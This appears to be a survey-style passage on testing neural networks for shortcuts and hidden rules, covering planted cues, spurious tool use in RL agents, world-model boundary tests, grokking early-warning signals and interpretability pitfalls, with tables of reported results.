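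Yang, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10 while writing out every step. They planted shortcuts by including a cue in the written steps that always agreed with the answer during training. In the test, they broke this link and measured the shortcut rate, the share of answers that matched the cue.

In one version, the cue is an intermediate result z. The expression squares z twice and adds a second number, all modulo 10. In training, the second number makes the total equal z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 1, so the second number is 2. If the second number in the test is 5 instead, the correct answer is 6, but a network that copies z answers 3.

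For comparison, the researchers trained a second network that saw only the subproblem it was working on, which hid the cue. Each figure comes from 300 expressions.

| Cue | Accuracy, cue intact | Accuracy, cue broken | Shortcut rate | Accuracy, cue broken and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intermediate result | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number used inside a helper step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
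| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where an intermediate result is 0 | 100% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer is at an odd or even position | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The last column confirms that the test questions were still solvable. The shortcut rate shows which wrong rule the model followed, since random guesses would match a cue with ten possible values only about 10% of the time. However, for the sum of the last three results, about a fifth of the answers were neither correct nor equal to the cue. For odd and even positions, there are only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matches the cue and the shortcut rate gives no information beyond the accuracy.

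The comparison fails if the second network can work out the hidden cue, z. The researchers squared z twice, which gives 1 whether z is 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the network cannot tell these values apart from the result. They excluded versions in which the result would let it work out z.

This design requires researchers to name the shortcut in advance. The planted cues predicted the answer perfectly in training, so the results show that a network will use such a cue when it is available, but they don't measure how often ordinary data contain one.

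A theorem in the same paper suggests a test for shortcuts that doesn't require naming a cue in advance. Suppose a network has learned a rule that uses the whole text and is shorter than any rule that fits using only the current subproblem. The network must then answer at least one familiar subproblem differently when that subproblem appears alone. A tester can therefore present familiar subproblems on their own and check whether the answers change.

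### Cues that trigger an unnecessary tool

A shortcut can also affect the steps an agent takes while leaving its final answer correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag resembling an entry in a web index. They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue.

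| Cue | Test problems | Search rate, without / with cue | Accuracy, without / with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | DeepMath | 2.7% / 22.6% | 54.0% / 53.4% |
| Web index tag | GSM8K | 0.9% / 40.1% | 84.4% / 83.0% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% / 9.5% | 57.8% / 56.4% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% / 21.3% | 89.2% / 86.4% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | DeepMath | 1.7% / 23.4% | 57.4% / 48.8% |
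| Instruction to mark the final answer | GSM8K | 0.0% / 9.5% | 93.4% / 81.6% |

The web index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Anyone who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the increase in searching.

Comparing the same question with and without a cue measures the cue's effect, but not whether the agent learned to respond to the cue during this training. The researchers therefore also tested agents trained without the cues. The three cues in the table raised those agents' search rates by at most 1.8 points. A line that usually begins a Python script raised Python use on one set of factual questions by 4.6 points in an agent trained with it and by 5.3 points in an agent trained without it, so the 4.6-point increase is not evidence that the agent learned to respond to the line during this training.

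A negative result can also mislead. When cues that suggested code were attached to the mathematics problems in training, they caused little or no extra Python use. The agent had made almost no progress on those problems, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. The researchers suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the agent can use the tool well, so a test early in training could miss a shortcut that forms later. Code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning also mattered.

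Weakening the link between the answer-marking instruction and the factual questions reduced the effect. The increase on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the instruction were factual, and zero when 70% were. The exact threshold is uncertain because the experiment used one model and one run per condition.

### Testing whether a model distinguishes states

When the intended rule is an automaton, a tester doesn't need to specify a shortcut to check whether a model distinguishes the automaton's states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases such a test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The theorem implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other.

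A common test checks whether a model's most likely next symbol is valid, but a model can pass it without tracking state. One example is a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. When it is locked, the valid symbols are "coin", which unlocks it, and "wait", which changes nothing. When it is unlocked, they are "push", which locks it again, and "wait". A model that always predicts "wait" therefore gets a perfect score.

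The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states contains the continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, and whose shorter prefixes are each valid from both states or from neither. For continuations of up to three symbols, the boundary between unlocked and locked contains "push", "wait, push" and "wait, wait, push".

Suppose a model looks only at the last two symbols and accepts anything after two waits. The sequence "coin" leaves the turnstile unlocked, and "coin, push" leaves it locked.

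| Continuation | Model after "coin" | Model after "coin, push" | Does the model separate the states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| wait, push | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| wait, wait, push | Accepts | Accepts | No |

Let B be the true boundary and B_M the one implied by the model's behaviour. Let W₁ and W₂ be the continuations that are valid from the two states, and M₁ and M₂ those that the model accepts after the two sequences. Then

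recall = |B ∩ (M₁ \ M₂)| / |B|,

precision = |B_M ∩ (W₁ \ W₂)| / |B_M|,

where the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, here 2/3. Precision is the share of the model's own differences that are real, here 2/2.

Vafa and colleagues call this comparison of different states the distinction test. Their compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. For example, "coin" and "coin, wait, wait" both leave the turnstile unlocked, but the model accepts another "coin" only after the second sequence. A pair gets a precision of 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both sequences, and 0 if there is any difference.

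### Maps, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
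|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The results of forced detours were consistent with these scores. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of the turns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the Manhattan test with four training methods. All four models scored 100% on legal next turns, although one had learned a visibly more consistent map.

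Two models trained on the board game Othello also performed similarly on ordinary tests. The one trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. With random detours on 10% of moves, the first model produced valid games 97% of the time and the second 5% of the time.

The researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when judging which further statements were possible, it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

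These scores depend on what counts as accepting a continuation, because a neural network gives every symbol some probability. Vafa and colleagues required each symbol to have a probability above 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.0001, the random-walk model did much better on compression, but at 0.000001 it almost stopped distinguishing states.

| Cutoff | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
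| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The two models trained on shortest routes did poorly at every cutoff on at least one measure, so the evidence against them is stronger. But they may give a legal turn a low probability because it is wasteful, since shortest routes never contain wasteful turns.

### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cutoff by looking only at the move a model makes. They trained 24 chess models and had an adversary play White against each. The adversary made only legal moves and won if the model replied with an illegal one. Every model made illegal replies.

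The error rate depended heavily on how the opponent chose its moves. One model, trained by ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games, made an illegal move at some point in 17% of games when White played the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability. This rose to 67% when White moved at random, and to 97% when White chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. An error rate therefore depends on the source of the inputs as well as on the model.

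One illegal move proves that a model has not fully learned the rules, but it doesn't show what the model learned instead. The most effective adversary also needs access to the model's probabilities. Passing the test would prove little, since the turnstile model that always predicts "wait" never makes an illegal move. Boundary recall would expose that model, because the model treats both states alike.

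### Finding cues that nobody has named

Nobody can write down the automaton for ordinary text, and a tester may not know which cues to plant or remove. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in four steps.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
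2. The program runs each pattern on the training data and keeps those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second one checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the label drops enough, the pattern counts as a cue the classifier uses.

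Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, including word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six; both are older language models. One of the ten patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten, but neither classifier relied on it, so a strong association in the data doesn't show that a model uses it.

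HANS, an independent test made up of sentence pairs on which word overlap is misleading, supports the findings. Training BERT to rely less on the discovered cues raised its accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%. On film reviews, the search found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but removing them while preserving the sentiment had almost no effect. The researchers expected this because these words are part of what the task measures.

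In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label. The method's threshold for an effect is only three percentage points, so faulty edits alone could produce some small effects. When several patterns occur together, the edits usually remove them all at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

The method also cannot test for some shortcuts, including those that depend on topic or style and cannot be written as a short piece of code. Counting brackets can be written that way, but the method could not test for it on the original bracket data. Step 3 needs unbalanced strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the training set has none. Step 4 would have to make those numbers unequal while keeping the string balanced, which is impossible.

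### Repeated tries and close variants

Testers can also ask a model the same question several times and in slightly different forms. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models this way on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

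The main score for a family of four variants is the probability that all 16 answers are correct when the researchers randomly draw four of the model's six tries on each variant. If c_j of the six tries on variant j are correct, this probability is the product of C(c_j, 4)/C(6, 4) over the four variants, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a family score of C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

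The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the stricter measure, on which GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

This gap alone does not show that the models use shortcuts. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The actual scores were higher because errors clustered on particular questions. Occasional mistakes in applying the intended rule would also lower the score. A model that always counts brackets would make the same mistakes every time, so repeating a question cannot expose a consistent shortcut. A variant can expose one only if the shortcut and the rule give different answers to it.

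In Kelly and colleagues' analysis, most of the errors seem to have had other causes. A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as misreadings of an image. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones, so many of its text errors were slips that more reasoning could prevent. The researchers had selected questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the scores do not estimate reliability on everyday questions.

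In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers. The models might share a shortcut that fails on that variant, or the variant might be harder to see. In 8% of wrong answers, a model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle although the question had changed a key detail, or it accepted a false premise. The puzzle errors are better evidence of a shortcut, because a model that recalled the familiar solution would give that particular wrong answer. A tester could check this by comparing results on the altered puzzle with results on an equally hard one that has no well-known version.

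## Detecting shortcuts from a model's internals

Output tests can expose a shortcut only on inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A tester who lacks such inputs, or who wants to know what a network is learning before its answers change, can examine its weights and activations instead. In grokking, for example, test accuracy can stay flat for thousands of steps while the rule forms, and Nanda and colleagues found a way to measure that progress.

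### Restricted and excluded loss

The researchers' trained network added numbers modulo 113 using five frequencies. They wrote its output scores for all pairs of numbers as a sum of waves, then defined two quantities they could calculate at any point in training.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those that the rotation method uses at the five key frequencies. It is low only if the rule works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so this deletion does little harm while the network relies on memorisation.

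Suppose the rule adds 4 points to the right answer on every pair. The memorised part adds 5 points to the right answer on a training pair, but 5 points to a wrong answer on a new pair. The network therefore gets the new pair wrong, by 5 points to 4. Removing the memorised part makes the network get that pair right, so restricted loss can fall before test accuracy rises.

| Stage (epochs) | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
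|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (0–1,400) | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup (9,400–14,000) | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the key frequencies from the finished network's feedforward activations, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27. That is worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, so the network seems to have had no other working method.

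Both measures depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. The measures can therefore be used to reconstruct how the rule formed, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot use them to predict when a network will generalise.

### Signals that do not require knowing the rule

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposes a warning signal based on the loss landscape, meaning the way the loss varies with the weights. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. Update the network on A and then B, then return to the same starting weights and update on B and then A. If the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, both orders lead to the same weights. If the landscape curves, they usually do not. The commutator defect measures the difference:

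D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its value early in training.

After testing this on arithmetic, Xu (2026) tried two other tasks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. In the first, the SCAN benchmark, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the second, a network trained on only 50 strings reads 24 brackets and reports the nesting depth at each one.

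Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures the network's representations using the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR). This ratio divides the average squared distance between the centres of different classes by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. In modular arithmetic, all pairs with the same answer form a class.

For instance, if one class has points at 0 and 2 on a line and another has points at 10 and 12, the centres are 10 apart and every point is 1 from its centre, so the ratio is 10²/1² = 100. If one class instead has points at 0 and 10 and the other has points at 2 and 12, the centres are 2 apart and every point is 5 from its centre, so the ratio is 2²/5² = 0.16. Golwala calculates ILDR on held-out examples and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

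| Signal | Task | Generalising runs with an early alarm | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | SCAN | 11 of 12 | 800–112,000 |
| Commutator defect | Bracket depth | 14 or 15 of 15 (the paper gives both) | 200–65,000 |
| ILDR | Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 of 8 | 500–1,300 |
| ILDR | Permutations of five objects | 1 of 1 | 14,800 |

In Xu's arithmetic experiments, the lead was 600 to 1,600 steps at the standard learning rate. The longest leads in the table come from very slow training.

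Lead times also depend on when a researcher decides that a network has generalised. For bracket depth, Xu usually required accuracy of at least 98% for three measurements in a row. At a learning rate of 0.001, this gave leads of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps for three seeds. In another analysis, Xu used the point where accuracy reached 95%, and the leads for the same seeds were 400, 1,200 and 800 steps.

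ILDR could not give a warning when Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the multiplication table, because the alarm needs a baseline from step 3,000 and those networks generalised at steps 3,000 and 3,100. Even after an alarm, a network may not yet have learned the rule. When Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after the alarm, their accuracy ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%.

A network can also lose a rule after learning it, and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* looks for signs of this without using any data. The method shuffles the entries of each weight matrix and checks for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix. These outsized eigenvalues appeared when test accuracy collapsed. Weight norms, activation sparsity and two other indicators tracked the earlier stages of grokking but did not detect the collapse.

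### How often the alarms are false

An alarm is useful only if it does not go off when a network will not generalise. Golwala did not measure this. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs, but this means only that none of the six generalised, and the alarm may still have gone off. In the arithmetic experiments, the defect rose 30- to 50-fold on tasks that the networks never learned to generalise, well above the tenfold rise that forms part of the alarm's threshold.

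Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms. They recorded the probabilities a network gave to the right answers on 100 training examples and fitted a linear model to how these changed over a short period. A poor fit suggests that the network is changing in an unusual way. They tested several thresholds for a poor fit on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

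| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error above 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error above 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The middle rule, which the researchers had chosen in advance, raised ten alarms, six of which were false. On another group of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs.

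Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, got better results by using a known mechanism. An induction head needs an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that earlier head as the alarm. In 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language with repeated passages, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the network could copy repeated text. There were no false alarms in 15 networks that could not form induction heads, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs by timing equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

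Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. The earlier head now formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, so each produced a false alarm. Also requiring some improvement in copying removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The delay between the alarm and the ability appearing depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a forecast that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the alarm step, with a range around that figure. In a new test, the ability appeared within the forecast range in all five runs.

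### Information that is present but unused

Researchers often look for an intended rule in a network by checking whether they can read the rule's intermediate results from the network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested this approach on data from hidden Markov models, where the correct description is known. These models move between hidden states at random and produce a visible symbol in each state. X used four states and six symbols, in three versions that differed in how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state. In one state, for example, the most common symbol appeared 78%, 45% or 24% of the time, depending on the version.

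X trained five small transformers on each version, and all 15 came close to the best possible predictions. The test then had four steps.

1. Sort the network's activations into four clusters.
2. Match each cluster to a hidden state.
3. Count how often the activations move from one cluster to another on new sequences.
4. Compare these frequencies with the true transition probabilities.

The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. For comparison, X repeated the test with untrained networks and with shuffled cluster labels.

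| What the symbols reveal | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Some | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, comparing the trained networks only with the shuffled labels would overstate how much training taught them about the hidden states. The untrained networks did almost as well, because even random weights pass on information about recent symbols. Only the middle row shows a clear benefit from training. Probes for the probabilities of the hidden states worked about equally well on trained and untrained networks.

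To test whether the trained networks used the clusters, X replaced an activation with one from another sequence. Replacements from a different cluster changed the predictions more than replacements from the same cluster, by 0.227 when the symbols revealed a lot, 0.072 when they revealed some and 0.002 when they revealed little. So the networks in the last group did not rely much on four separate states, even though they predicted almost perfectly. A smoother representation of the probabilities would fit these results.

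The test was easier than a real investigation would be, since X supplied the correct number of states and used the true states to label the clusters. Someone studying a language model usually wouldn't know how many states there are or what they are.

### Attention patterns that do not reveal the rule

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must identify the last unmatched opening bracket. One might naturally expect attention to concentrate on that bracket, much as a program reads the top of a stack.

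The researchers prove that a network can work without this pattern. For a restricted class of networks, the main requirement for being correct on strings of every length is a balance condition, under which the contributions of matching brackets to the second layer cancel out. Suppose they don't cancel, and each matching pair adds u while the rest of the string adds v. After β identical pairs, the total is v + βu. The network rescales this total to a fixed length, so as β grows, the contribution of v, which carries the information about which brackets are still open, shrinks toward zero.

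Attention spread evenly over the string can satisfy this condition. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, and what remains shows that "[" is still open. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, accuracy exceeded 99%.

Ordinary training did not reliably produce the stack-like pattern either. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy in distribution, but their attention patterns varied greatly with their starting weights. Across 40 sets of starting weights, the average squared difference between attention patterns on one test string was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

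These networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Those that came closer to satisfying the balance condition tended to do better. Performance also improved when the researchers penalised networks for changing their output after matched brackets were added to the start of a string. The balance condition was therefore a better guide to length generalisation than whether the attention pattern looked like a stack.

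Looking at a single weight matrix can also mislead. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different functions can contain the same matrix, if both are made by deleting weights from a large enough random network.

### Signatures that several algorithms share

Different algorithms can also produce the same recognisable pattern. In Howe's second language, a head that attended to the previous token looked like half of an induction head but served another purpose. Li, Guo and Andreas similarly warned that in permutation tracking, a messier algorithm could produce the same probing and patching results as the associative one.

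Researchers can reduce this risk by finding a test on which the candidate algorithms should behave differently. Comparing permutations of the same and opposite parity provided such a test for the associative and parity-associative algorithms, but it cannot rule out an algorithm that nobody has considered.

### Circuits that explain only the inputs tested

Researchers often identify a circuit by removing parts of a network and keeping those that affect its output, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains. The circuit they find depends on the inputs they use. Suppose a network checks that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and that the running total never drops below zero. In the bracket data of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, every unbalanced training string had unequal numbers. Removing the second check would not change any answer on those strings. The remaining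 circuit would only count brackets, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses a shortcut.

A circuit that reproduces only a model's in-distribution answers could also miss a rule the model uses on unfamiliar strings. Eighteen of the single-layer models judged such strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that could not explain their in-distribution answers.

For addition modulo 113, researchers can avoid this problem by testing all 12,769 pairs. Nobody can test every input to a language model.

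### What carries over to large language models

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. They urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network, a problem that X's untrained networks illustrate. They also describe a gap between what models can do and people's understanding of how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

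By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few active features, on models with billions of weights. But extracting features does not guarantee a better explanation. In X's experiments, a sparse autoencoder made the recovered transitions worse in two of the three versions and did not improve them in the third. One risk of using interpretability for safety, according to Barez and colleagues, is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. They treat interpretability as one method to combine with behavioural tests.

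Howe found some evidence that the same order of events also holds in models trained on ordinary text. In saved versions of five Pythia models and two generations of OLMo, the head that attends to the previous token formed before the models could copy repeated text. After a billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the head but could not yet copy. It could copy by the next version tested, at 21 billion tokens.

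These public models cannot show whether forecasts work for individual runs, because all five Pythia models gained the ability at the same point in training. Developers of the largest models also usually have only one run, with no comparison runs in which the ability cannot form. Howe suggests training such comparison models deliberately, but the method still needs a known precursor, and most capabilities that developers worry about have no known precursor.
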